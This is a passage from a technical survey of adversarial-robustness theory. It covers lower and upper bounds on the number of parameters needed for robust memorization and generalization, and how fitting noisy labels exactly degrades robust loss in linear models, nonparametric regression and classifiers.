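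Since the VC dimension is at most of order $p^2$, Li and colleagues conclude that robust memorization needs at least order $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. For MNIST that is about 6,900, compared with the 47 million that suffice. Much of the gap arises because the $p^2$ bound allows any number of layers. If the number of layers is fixed, the VC dimension is at most of order $p\log p$, and the same argument gives a lower bound of nearly $nd$ parameters.

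### How the count depends on the radius

The two balls in each cluster nearly touch, so the argument applies only when the robustness ratio $\rho$ is close to 1. Kim and colleagues show that it works for $\rho\ge\sqrt{1-1/d}$, a threshold of 0.9994 when $d=784$. For smaller ratios, a pair of training points forces the network to shatter about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ points instead of $d$, or about 5 points at $\rho=0.9$.

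Their full lower bound for Euclidean perturbations is of order

$$\big(\rho^2\min\{n,d\}+1\big)\,d+\min\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt n .$$

The first term comes from the width of the first hidden layer, and the second from the VC dimension. Width matters because of examples like this one, where the origin has one label and the $d$ unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$ have the other. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix with one row per neuron. If it has $m<d$ neurons, changes in at least $d-m$ directions don't affect its output. Some $e_i$ always lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the space these directions span. The adversary can move both $e_i$ and the origin by up to $r=\rho/2$. If $\rho>\sqrt{m/d}$, it can make the two inputs differ only in these directions, so the network gives them the same output. The first layer therefore needs at least $\rho^2d$ neurons, which is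 about 635 for $d=784$ and $\rho=0.9$.

Each of these neurons has $d$ incoming weights, but most of them can be zero. A first layer that copies the input has $d^2$ weights, of which $d$ are nonzero. Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, while Kim and colleagues mainly count all of them. At large ratios, about $nd$ parameters suffice under the first count and about $nd^2$ under the second. The table applies the bounds to a data set the size of MNIST, omitting constants and logarithms.

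| Robustness ratio $\rho$ | Sufficient, nonzero weights | Sufficient, all weights | Necessary, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 million | 300 million | 56,000 |
| 0.9 | 38 million | 24 billion | 500,000 |

If only nonzero weights count, the width argument no longer helps, and the lower bound is just a few hundred in every row.

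In the first row, robustness requires no extra parameters. The network first projects the inputs to about $\log n$ dimensions and divides that space into a grid of cells. If the balls are small enough, one can shift the grid so that each ball lies inside a single cell. The network then only has to store a label for each occupied cell, which takes about $\sqrt n$ parameters by the construction of Vardi and colleagues. Each ball rules out some shifts, so with more points the balls must be smaller. The guarantee holds up to $\rho=1/(5n\sqrt d)$, or about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ here. This row also shows that the $\sqrt{nd}$ bound does not hold in general, since 1,000 parameters is well below 6,900.

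For ratios between there and $1/(5\sqrt d)\approx0.007$, Kim and colleagues obtain a count of order $nd^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$, or about 10,000 at $\rho=0.001$. However, their ReLU network gives the wrong label in a small part of some balls. This part can be made arbitrarily small, which is good enough against random perturbations, but an adversary needs only one wrong point. The table therefore uses an earlier bound of order $n$, from a construction by Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) that has no such errors.

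At larger ratios, the network cannot project to so few dimensions. Projecting to $m$ dimensions shrinks distances by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, as with the projected bumps earlier, but the balls keep their radius, so they stay apart only if $m$ is at least of order $\rho^2d$. With $m$ of that order, the network solves the problem in $m$ dimensions using about $nm$, or $n\rho^2d$, nonzero weights.

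None of these constructions gives a method for finding the weights. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss in a wide enough network, but the width in their explicit example grows exponentially with $d$. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved that polynomial width and running time are enough to reach a low robust training loss with ReLU networks, under assumptions they describe as natural.

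### New inputs from separated classes

Separation alone guarantees that some classifier is robust on all new inputs. For two classes $A$ (positive) and $B$ (negative) in the unit cube, Li and colleagues use

$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)} ,$$

a variant of the formula of Yang and colleagues. If $x'$ is within $r=\rho\epsilon$ of a point in $A$, its distance to $B$ is at least $(2-\rho)\epsilon$, and so $f^*(x')\ge1-\rho$. Any network that approximates $f^*$ to within less than $1-\rho$ therefore has the right sign there. The slope of $f^*$ is at most $1/\epsilon$, and a ReLU network can approximate such a function with about $((1-\rho)\epsilon)^{-d}$ parameters, essentially by storing its values on a fine grid. With $\epsilon=0.25$ and $\rho=0.5$, that is $8^d$.

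In the worst case, an exponential number of parameters is also necessary, but the simplest proof does not involve robustness. If the inputs lie on a grid with spacing $2\epsilon$ and are labeled arbitrarily, a network that can fit every labeling shatters about $(2\epsilon)^{-d}$ points. It therefore needs about $(2\epsilon)^{-d/2}$ parameters even to classify the unaltered inputs. This argument cannot explain why real networks do well on unaltered inputs and badly on altered ones, so Li and colleagues looked for data on which clean classification is trivial but robust classification is still hard.

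### The exponential lower bound

Let $K=\lfloor1/(2\epsilon)\rfloor$, and let each of the first $d-1$ coordinates take one of the values $1/K,2/K,\dots,1$. With the last coordinate fixed at $1/2$, this gives $G=K^{d-1}$ grid points on a hyperplane, each at the middle of its own cell. A rule $\phi$ assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each of them, in any pattern. The data consist of one input per grid point, moved off the hyperplane by a tiny distance $\eta$, upward if the label is $+1$ and downward if it is $-1$:

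$$x=\Big(\frac{i_1}{K},\dots,\frac{i_{d-1}}{K},\ \frac12+\eta\,\phi(i_1,\dots,i_{d-1})\Big).$$

Prach and Lampert's data have the same form with two values per coordinate. Inputs with different labels belong to different grid points, so at least one coordinate differs by $1/K\ge2\epsilon$. The classes are therefore $2\epsilon$ apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no matter how small $\eta$ is.

The linear classifier that checks whether the last coordinate exceeds $1/2$ has zero clean error. Li and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can learn a linear classifier with clean test error at most $\beta$ from about $d/\beta^2$ examples.

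Let $\eta$ be at most the perturbation radius $r$. The adversary can then move an input to its grid point, so a classifier that is robust at that input must give the grid point the label $\phi$. The grid points are the same for every rule, but their labels can be anything. If a network could achieve zero robust test error for every rule, using different weights for each if needed, it would shatter all $G$ grid points, so its VC dimension would be at least $K^{d-1}$.

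Allowing some error makes little difference. Suppose that all $G$ inputs are equally likely and that, for every rule, some choice of weights has a robust test error of at most 10%. With those weights, the network labels at least $0.9G$ grid points correctly. For each of the $2^G$ rules, it therefore labels every point correctly in at least $\binom{0.9G}{V}$ sets of $V=G/2$ grid points. The same set with the same labels can arise from at most $2^{G-V}$ rules, because those rules can differ only at the $G-V$ points outside the set. The network can therefore produce at least $2^V\binom{0.9G}{V}$ different labeled sets.

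There are only $\binom GV$ ways to choose $V$ grid points. For at least one choice, the number of labelings the network can produce is therefore at least

$$\frac{2^V\binom{0.9G}{V}}{\binom{G}{V}}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{2(0.9G-V)}{G-V}\right)^{V}=1.6^{V}.$$

A class with VC dimension $k\le V$ can produce at most $(eV/k)^k$ labelings of $V$ points, by a standard result. For $k=V/10$ this is about $1.39^V$, which is too few, so the VC dimension must be larger than $V/10$, that is, larger than $K^{d-1}/20$.

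It remains to turn the VC dimension into a number of parameters. Networks for different rules might have different architectures, so Li and colleagues embed every network with at most $M$ parameters in one large network with about $M$ layers of $M$ neurons. This network has up to $M^3$ parameters, and its VC dimension is at most of order $(M^3)^2=M^6$. Hence $M$ must be at least of order

$$K^{(d-1)/6}\approx(2\epsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}.$$

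Below this size, there is a rule $\phi$ for which the robust test error exceeds 10% for every choice of weights. If the input distribution is not uniform but gives each input at least $\mu$ times its uniform probability, the error is still at least of order $\mu$. For Euclidean perturbations, the same proof works with a set of well-spaced points in place of the grid. The result also extends to other models, such as sigmoid networks, whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

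The perturbation radius can be any fixed fraction of $\epsilon$, however small. But the data change with the radius, because $\eta$ can be at most $r$. For a fixed data set, the linear classifier is perfectly robust at every radius below $\eta$.

### How large the bound is

With $2\epsilon=0.5$, the formula gives $2^{30/6}=32$ parameters at $d=31$, about as many as the linear classifier has, and about $2\times10^{39}$ at $d=784$. The exponential can stay small in moderate dimension because its exponent is divided by 6.

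The division by 6 comes mostly from the embedding step. Kim and colleagues note that the limit of order $p^2$ on the VC dimension holds for the class of all networks with at most $p$ nonzero weights, whatever their architecture. Using this limit directly gives a bound of order $K^{(d-1)/2}$, or about 33,000 for $d=31$. This exponent is the best possible for these data because a network can round each coordinate to its grid value, combine the results into one whole number, and look up the label with about $\sqrt G$ very precise weights.

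Ordinary networks do not have such weights. If each weight has 32 bits, a given architecture with $p$ weights can represent at most $2^{32p}$ classifiers. Each classifier agrees with at most about $2^{0.47G}$ of the $2^G$ rules on at least 90% of the grid points. For the architecture to reach this agreement with every rule, we need $32p+0.47G\ge G$, so $p$ must be at least about $G/60$. With half that many weights, it can do so for at most a fraction $2^{-0.26G}$ of the rules, so it fails on nearly all of them. The table gives the three bounds for $2\epsilon=0.5$, with unknown constants and logarithms omitted from the first two.

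| Dimension $d$ | $K^{(d-1)/6}$ | $K^{(d-1)/2}$ | 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 32 | 33,000 | 18 million |
| 101 | 100,000 | $10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{28}$ |
| 784 | $2\times10^{39}$ | $7\times10^{117}$ | $8\times10^{233}$ |

The parameter counts in the last column are close to the number needed to robustly memorize all $G$ possible inputs. When labels are arbitrary, robustly classifying new inputs amounts to memorizing every possible input, and the counts are exponential because the number of possible inputs is.

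### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the number of pixels may be the wrong dimension to use. Li and colleagues therefore consider inputs on a $k$-dimensional surface inside the $d$-dimensional cube. For suitably regular surfaces, a network can be perfectly robust with about

$$\Big(\frac{(1-\rho)\,\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\Big)^{-\tilde k}$$

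parameters, where $\tilde k$ is of order $k\log d$. The proof covers the surface with small patches and projects each patch to $\tilde k$ dimensions, which roughly preserves the relative distances within it. It then approximates $f^*$ on each patch and joins the pieces smoothly.

For CIFAR-10, the closest images from different classes are 0.212 apart, the usual ratio is 0.29, and estimates of the intrinsic dimension go up to 26. The construction for the full cube would need around $10^{3450}$ parameters. The construction for the surface would need around $10^{74}$ even if $\tilde k$ were only 26, which is still far too many for any real model.

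The surface bound of Li and colleagues also assumes a weaker adversary, which must keep the altered input on the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a tube around the surface, and the theorem does not cover the part of the tube that lies off the surface.

In the other direction, Li and colleagues prove that some pairs of separated classes on the surface require at least order

$$\Big(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

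parameters, provided the surface meets a condition on its curvature. The exponential dependence on $k$ is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. But the bound exceeds 1 only if $2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}$ is below 1. With the CIFAR-10 values it is about 2.3, so the bound gives no information there. At a separation of 0.01 instead of 0.212, it would be of order $10^{12}$.

### Clean, patched and robust classifiers

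Li and Li use these counts to suggest why adversarial training might produce a classifier that is robust only at the training points. They start from an accurate but fragile classifier whose size is polynomial in $d$. Patching it at the $n$ training points takes about $nd$ further parameters, because each patch needs only a distance computation and a soft threshold. For some distributions that meet their assumptions, a classifier that is robust on new inputs needs exponentially many. In their notation, with $\tilde O$ hiding logarithms,

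$$\underbrace{\text{clean}}_{\mathrm{poly}(d)}\ \lesssim\ \underbrace{\text{patched}}_{\mathrm{poly}(d)+\tilde O(nd)}\ \ll\ \underbrace{\text{robust}}_{\text{exponential in }d}.$$

The grid data with $K=2$ and 60,000 training examples show the size of these steps.

| Classifier | Robust training error | Robust test error | Parameters, $d=31$ | Parameters, $d=101$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 32 | 102 |
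| Patched linear | 0% | above 99.9% | about 2 million | about 6 million |
| Robust, 32-bit weights | not specified | at most 10% | at least 18 million | at least $2\times10^{28}$ |

In 101 dimensions, a network with 10 million parameters can fit every training ball but cannot be robust on new inputs for a typical rule. Minimizing the robust training loss must therefore produce something like the patched classifier, since no network of that size can do better. In 31 dimensions, a network with a billion parameters could be robust, but 60,000 examples out of a billion possible inputs would be too few to determine an arbitrary rule.

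The last step in the ordering holds only for particular distributions. Some data that satisfy Li and Li's assumptions have a small robust classifier as well as the fragile one. Their theorem shows that an exponential gap can occur under these assumptions, not that it always does.

### Whether real data are this hard

The lower bound depends on labels that follow no pattern. On the grid data, a robust network can round the first $d-1$ coordinates with about $Kd$ neurons and then compute $\phi$ from the result. Robust classification therefore needs essentially as many parameters as computing $\phi$ does. If $\phi$ depends only on the first coordinate, a linear classifier is robust. Even a rule that looks irregular can require few parameters. For example, if the label flips with every step to a neighboring grid point, it depends only on whether $i_1+\dots+i_{d-1}$ is even or odd, and a network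 can compute this with on the order of $Kd$ parameters by feeding the sum into a zigzag function.

Real labels have considerable structure. People can still read digits and name objects after the small perturbations used in these experiments, and a human brain has only about $10^{14}$ or $10^{15}$ connections. A robust classifier for handwritten digits must therefore exist with far fewer than $10^{39}$ parameters, although this does not show how small it could be or whether a standard network could represent it efficiently.

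Li and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case data may lack the structure of real data, and they try to add some in two further settings. Linear separability does not help, because it gives only the last coordinate a simple relationship to the label, and a small perturbation can change that coordinate. It would help if the label had a simple relationship to features that a small perturbation cannot change. Li and colleagues leave open which reasonable assumptions on the data would allow networks of polynomial size to achieve a low robust test error.

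They nevertheless conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new inputs because practical models have limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. The theorem is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence for it on photographs is weak. CIFAR-10 models that reach 75% accuracy under attack already do far better than the patched classifier would on grid data. Their remaining errors could come from too few parameters, too few examples or the way training uses them, and a worst-case bound cannot separate these causes.

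Robust generalization can also fail even when model size is not an obstacle. In the data model that Li and Li use to study training, a linear function is robust to the attacks they allow, but adversarial training still ends with a robust test error of about one half.

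## What exact fitting of the training labels costs on new inputs

A model large enough to be robust on new inputs may still fail on them because training makes it reproduce every training label. If some labels are noisy, an exact fit takes wrong values at those training points. An adversary can then move a new input onto one of those points or exploit the steep slopes around it. The harm depends on the noise, how densely the training points lie, and which exact fit training finds. In linear models, one can calculate this harm directly.

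### The worst-case loss of a linear model

Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. For changes of size at most $r$, this can be anything from $-r\lVert w\rVert_*$ to $r\lVert w\rVert_*$, where the dual norm $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over changes of size 1. As in Yin and colleagues' linear classifiers, it is the Euclidean length of $w$ for Euclidean perturbations and the sum of the absolute weights for $\ell_\infty$ ones. The adversary chooses the sign that makes the existing error larger, so

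$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=\big(|w\cdot x-y|+r\lVert w\rVert_*\big)^2 .$$

An exact fit has no residuals on the training set, so its robust training loss is $r^2\lVert w\rVert_*^2$. The exact fit with the smallest norm is therefore the most robust of the exact fits on the training data. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove that, for overparameterized linear models, this fit minimizes the robust training loss over all weight vectors, not just exact fits, up to a threshold radius computable from the data. Up to that radius, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm exact fit.

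For 10,000 mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels $\pm1$, the minimum-norm exact fit is $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$. It has length 100, so its robust training loss is $10{,}000\,r^2$. A model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. The two losses are equal at $r=0.01$, which is the threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues for this dataset. Adversarial training fits every label exactly below this threshold and produces the model that always outputs 0 above it.

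Penalizing the size of the weights reduces $\lVert w\rVert_*$ but leaves some training error. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives exact high-dimensional formulas for such penalties in adversarially trained linear models. The choice of penalty matters more as the radius grows, and the best choice is often the dual norm.

### Exact fitting without label noise

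Ridge regression minimizes the average squared training error plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, it approaches the minimum-norm exact fit. The penalty should help with noisy labels, since it keeps the model from fitting the noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove that it can also lower the robust test loss when every label is correct.

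Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ coordinates, and the label is exactly $\theta\cdot x$ for a true weight vector $\theta$ of length 1. Moving an input along $\theta$ would change its true label, so they allow only perturbations perpendicular to $\theta$. The true function then has a robust test loss of zero. An adversary can exploit only $w_\perp$, the part of $w$ perpendicular to $\theta$, and for Euclidean perturbations the closed form gives

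$$\text{robust test loss}=\lVert\theta-w\rVert^2+2r\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert\theta-w\rVert+r^2\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the clean test loss, which weights errors parallel and perpendicular to $\theta$ equally. The other two terms put extra weight on the perpendicular errors.

The minimum-norm exact fit is the projection of $\theta$ onto the space that the $n$ training inputs span. With $d=5n$, its squared length is about 1/5. Its component along $\theta$ is 0.2, which is 0.8 below the correct value of 1, and its perpendicular part has a squared length of $0.2-0.04=0.16$. The table gives the values from the formulas of Donhauser and colleagues for this case at $r=0.4$.

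| Penalty $\lambda$ | Squared error along $\theta$ | Squared length of $w_\perp$ | Clean test loss | Robust test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The exact fit has the lowest clean loss, but its robust loss is above 1, the robust loss of a model that always outputs 0. As $\lambda$ grows, the perpendicular part shrinks faster than the error along $\theta$ increases, and the robust loss falls, though only by about 7% here.

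For classification, Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained logistic regression with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, where the label was the sign of the first coordinate. With a small enough ridge penalty, the model correctly classified every allowed perturbation of every training example. Reducing the penalty well below that level substantially increased both clean and robust test error, as did running gradient descent for too long.

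Their explanation, which they support with simulations but do not prove, is that training without a penalty makes the classifier use too many coordinates. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary benefits from every nonzero weight, so the best classifier uses only the first coordinate. Without a penalty, training moves towards the classifier that maximizes the smallest training margin. In high dimension the examples are nearly perpendicular, so increasing the margin of the hardest ones takes extra weight on many irrelevant coordinates. With a strong penalty, training comes closer to maximizing the average margin, which takes fewer coordinates.

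In one experiment that fits this explanation particularly well, flipping enough training labels to make a perfect robust fit impossible lowered the unpenalized model's robust test error, although a well-chosen penalty lowered it more. But with Euclidean perturbations, the penalty made almost no difference to the classifiers.

They also tested for the effect on images of the digits 1 and 3 from MNIST. To remove doubtful labels, they first trained three small networks on the full training set and discarded every image that any of them took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Robust test accuracy was clearly higher at the best stopping point than at the end of training. If the filtering left only clean labels, this shows that the effect does not require noise. But stopping early changes more than the fit to the last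 few labels, so the experiment cannot isolate how much interpolation itself reduces robust accuracy.

### Fitting noise in a linear model

With noisy labels, the robust loss of an exact linear fit can grow without limit while its clean loss approaches the best possible value. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove this for the minimum-norm fit in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. Their conditions are essentially those Bartlett and colleagues gave for benign overfitting, where many low-variance directions absorb the noise.

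Suppose the label is the input's first coordinate, which has variance 1, plus noise of variance 0.25. Each input also has a million irrelevant coordinates of variance $10^{-6}$. Together, these small coordinates add about 1 to the input's squared length, and the vectors they form in different examples are nearly perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the noise $z_i$ in one label by adding $z_i$ times that example's small coordinates to its weights, which hardly changes its predictions for the other examples. Doing this for 10,000 examples adds weights with a total squared length of about $10{,}000\times0.25=2{,}500$.

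On an unaltered new input, these weights multiply coordinates of variance $10^{-6}$, so they add only about 0.0025 to the squared error. But their Euclidean norm is 50, so an adversary with $r=0.1$ can align the perturbation with them and change the output by 5, which adds about 25 to the squared error. The same perturbation changes the true function's output by at most 0.1.

In general, the squared length of the weights is at least of order $n\sigma^2/T$, where $T$ is the total variance of the small directions. Hao and Zhang show that this bound grows without limit under their conditions if the noise variance is large compared with $T/n$. They prove a similar result for wide two-layer networks in the neural tangent regime if the input dimension is much larger than the number of examples.

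They present this as disproving a conjecture, suggested by the law of robustness, that overparameterization with benign overfitting also helps robustness. The result is consistent with the law itself, under which a large number of parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but need not be sufficient. The law even gives the right order of magnitude in this example. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so adding parameters also adds dimensions in which the adversary can move, and $nd/p$ equals $n$ however large the model is. For an exact fit, the law's bound is then of order $\sigma\sqrt n=50$, if one ignores constants and the single informative coordinate.

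Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm is never larger than theirs. This limits how much the adversary can increase the error, which is why the effect is mild in Donhauser and colleagues' noiseless regression.

A ridge penalty solves the problem in the example. With $\lambda=0.01$, the weights that fit the noise shrink about a hundredfold, to a length of 0.5, but the weight on the first coordinate falls by only 1%. The excess robust loss drops from about 25 to about 0.01, and the clean loss also falls. But Hao and Zhang prove that a ridge penalty involves a tradeoff when the variances and the true weights decrease slowly from one direction to the next. Any penalty that keeps the robust loss bounded then makes the clean excess loss larger than that of the exact fit by a factor that grows without limit. The clean excess loss may still go to zero,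 but more slowly.

Fitting noisy labels does not always ruin robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies adversarially trained linear classifiers on two clusters of points with a small share of wrong labels. The classifiers fit even the wrong labels, yet their robust test error is close to the best possible. The proof requires moderate perturbations, cluster centers that move apart as the dimension grows, and a dimension of at least order $n^2\log n$ for $n$ training examples, which is about a billion when $n$ is 10,000. Classification also helps because only a change of sign counts as an error.

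### A lower bound for every interpolating function

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that when the training points are dense enough, every function that fits the labels exactly loses robustness, not only minimum-norm and maximum-margin fits. Their bounds hold regardless of the function's architecture, training algorithm or number of parameters.

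The inputs fill the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ fairly evenly, and each label is $y_i=f^*(x_i)+z_i$ with Gaussian noise $z_i$. The true function $f^*$ has smoothness $\beta$. Roughly, $\beta=1$ means that its slope has a fixed limit, and a larger $\beta$ means that its higher derivatives do too. Peng and Yang measure the robust excess loss

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B_r(x)}\big(f(x')-f^*(x)\big)^2 ,$$

which compares the prediction with the true value at the original input instead of with a noisy label. The minimax rate is the order of the smallest loss that any estimator can guarantee for all such $f^*$. Without a requirement to interpolate, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found it to be

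$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The first term arises because $f^*$ itself changes within the ball. The second is the usual error from estimating a function from $n$ noisy examples.

Now require the function to come within a tolerance $t$ of every training label. At $r=0$ the rate stays the same even for an exact fit, so interpolation costs nothing on unaltered inputs. For $r>0$ a third term appears:

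$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,x_i\in B_r(x)}\big(|z_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx ,$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is 0 if there is no training point in the ball.

To prove the lower bound, suppose that $f^*$ is zero everywhere, so the training labels are pure noise. The fitted function must then have an absolute value of at least $|z_i|-t$ at each $x_i$. For a new input $x$, the adversary can move to whichever training point within distance $r$ has the largest noise. This argument holds regardless of the function's size or its values between the training points.

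To show that exact fitting need not increase the loss further, Peng and Yang take a good smooth estimate and change its values only at the training points to fit the labels. This does not affect the clean test loss, because a new input almost never equals a training point. They also show that a continuous function can do the same if its spikes around the training points are narrow enough.

A ball of radius $r$ contains on the order of $nr^d$ training points on average. With $d=2$, $r=0.05$ and $n=400$, $nr^d$ is exactly 1, and a disc of that radius has an area of 0.00785 and contains about three training points on average. Apart from inputs near the edge of the square, only about 4% have no training point within distance $r$. The largest squared noise among the points within that distance averages about $2\sigma^2$, and an exact fit adds about this much to the robust error on new inputs.

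How much interpolation costs also depends on the tolerance.

| Tolerance $t$ | Extra cost of interpolation |
|---|---|
| At least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ | None, up to constants |
| Above a constant but at most of order $(\log n)^s$, with $s<1/2$ | At least $\min(nr^d,1)$ times a factor that shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$ |
| At most a constant times $\sigma$, including an exact fit | About $nr^d$ while this is small, at least a constant from $nr^d\approx1$ on, and about $\log(nr^d)$ once $nr^d$ is well above $\log n$ |

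The first row hardly counts as fitting the labels, because the largest of 10,000 Gaussian noise values is typically around $4\sigma$, and a tolerance of that size lets the function ignore nearly all of the noise.

Estimators that fit the training labels exactly also lose their clean rate at much smaller perturbation radii. Suppose $d=2$, $\beta=1$ and $n=10{,}000$. Ignoring constants, the best estimators without an interpolation requirement keep their clean rate up to a radius of about $n^{-1/4}=0.1$, while interpolating estimators keep it only up to about $n^{-3/4}=0.001$.

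### Why more data can hurt and higher dimension can help

At a fixed radius, additional training points give the adversary a larger choice of noisy values. If the 400 examples above become 40,000, a disc of radius 0.05 contains about 314 of them, and the largest squared noise rises from about $2\sigma^2$ to about $10\sigma^2$. An exact fit gets worse on attacked inputs and eventually does worse than always predicting 0. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. An estimator that averages neighboring labels improves as data are added.

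Increasing the dimension has the opposite effect, because $r^d$ shrinks quickly as $d$ grows. With 60,000 examples and $r=0.1$, $nr^d$ is 600 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it is $6\times10^{-6}$, the same figure as for the share of the unit ball that the training balls cover, so the adversary almost never has a training point within reach. High-dimensional problems are still hard, because the ordinary estimation term $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is large, but interpolation adds little to the loss that the best estimators already have.

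Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. This follows in their setting, which differs considerably from image classification. Their rates treat the dimension as fixed while $n$ grows, and images have too many dimensions for $nr^d$ to approach 1 at the usual radii. The extra term also disappears if the labels have no noise.

The result is formally about the hardest function in the smooth class, but the extra term appears even when $f^*$ is zero everywhere. The requirement of a close fit at every training point is more restrictive. For networks, Peng and Yang require the *sum* of the squared training errors to be at most a constant times $\sigma^2$. A network whose average squared error is half the noise level has fitted noise by the standard of the law of robustness, but it does not meet this condition.

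### Simulations and data on cars

Peng and Yang's simulations use one-dimensional inputs in $[-2, 2]$ and label noise with variance 0.5. In their first case, the true function is $x^3-x$. The table gives median losses over 100 repetitions with 80 training examples.

| Method | $r=0$ | $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
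| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows give the cleanest comparison, because the functions are identical except at the training points. Forcing the local polynomial to within 0.3 of the labels triples its loss under attack but doesn't change its loss without one. The singular kernel gives each training label unlimited weight at its own location, so it fits the labels exactly, with narrow spikes. Its clean loss is still low, but its loss under attack is more than five times that of the ordinary local polynomial. The network's results are harder to interpret, because it predicts poorly even without an attack and its results vary widely between repetitions.

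The results also show the curse of sample size. In the second case, with true function $x+\cos(3x)$ and $r=0.1$, raising the number of examples from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased the singular-kernel interpolator's loss from 1.233 to 2.246. On average, 4 training points lie within $r$ of an input in the smaller sample and 15 in the larger one. The largest squared noise averages about 1.2 among 4 points and 2.2 among 15, so noise at the training points accounts for nearly all of the interpolator's loss.

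They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict fuel consumption on 300 of the 392 cars in the Auto MPG data, and tested it on the rest. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the clean test loss rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681. The robust test loss at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Robust loss reached its minimum around epoch 20 and clean loss around epoch 30.

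With all the features as inputs, robust loss rose less, as the theory predicts, but the rise was still larger than the theory can easily explain. If the seven inputs were evenly spread, $nr^d$ would be only $3\times10^{-5}$, so training points within radius $r$ of a new input should contribute almost nothing. Car features are strongly correlated, which brings the points closer together. But longer training probably also makes the network steeper between the training points, an effect the lower bound does not measure.

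### Wrong labels in classification

In classification, noise takes the form of wrong labels. A classifier that fits a wrong label is wrong at that training point, so an adversary can succeed on any new input of the true class within distance $r$ of the point. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania et al., 2020) used this to prove the first lower bound on the robust error of all classifiers that fit noisy labels. The proof assumes that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing points of only one class.

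Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed these assumptions. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover all possible inputs, and let each label be wrong with probability $\eta$. If

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{q},$$

then with probability at least $1-q$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust test error of at least 1/4. The proof finds balls that together hold a large share of the data and contain enough points of one class each. With this many examples, each of these balls almost certainly also contains a mislabeled one.

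For inputs in the unit square, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 gives $N=100$. With 10% wrong labels and $q=0.05$, the guarantee requires about 66,000 examples. In ten dimensions, $N$ is $10^{10}$ and the guarantee requires about 21 trillion examples. For MNIST at a radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate is $10^{784}$.

They also show that no bound that holds for all classifiers and distributions can be much better. When inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and a simple threshold rule sets the true labels, some classifier fits $1.01^d$ noisy examples while its robust test error goes to zero as $d$ grows. It follows the true rule except at the mislabeled points, which are too far from typical new inputs for an adversary to reach.

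Trained networks are much more fragile than this. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to part of the MNIST training set and trained a convolutional network on it. As the share of random labels rose, error under attack rose sharply, while clean test error rose much more slowly. They found the same pattern in a simpler problem built from one image of a 0 and one of a 1 with added Gaussian noise. When they projected the network's internal representations onto two dimensions, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabeled training points.

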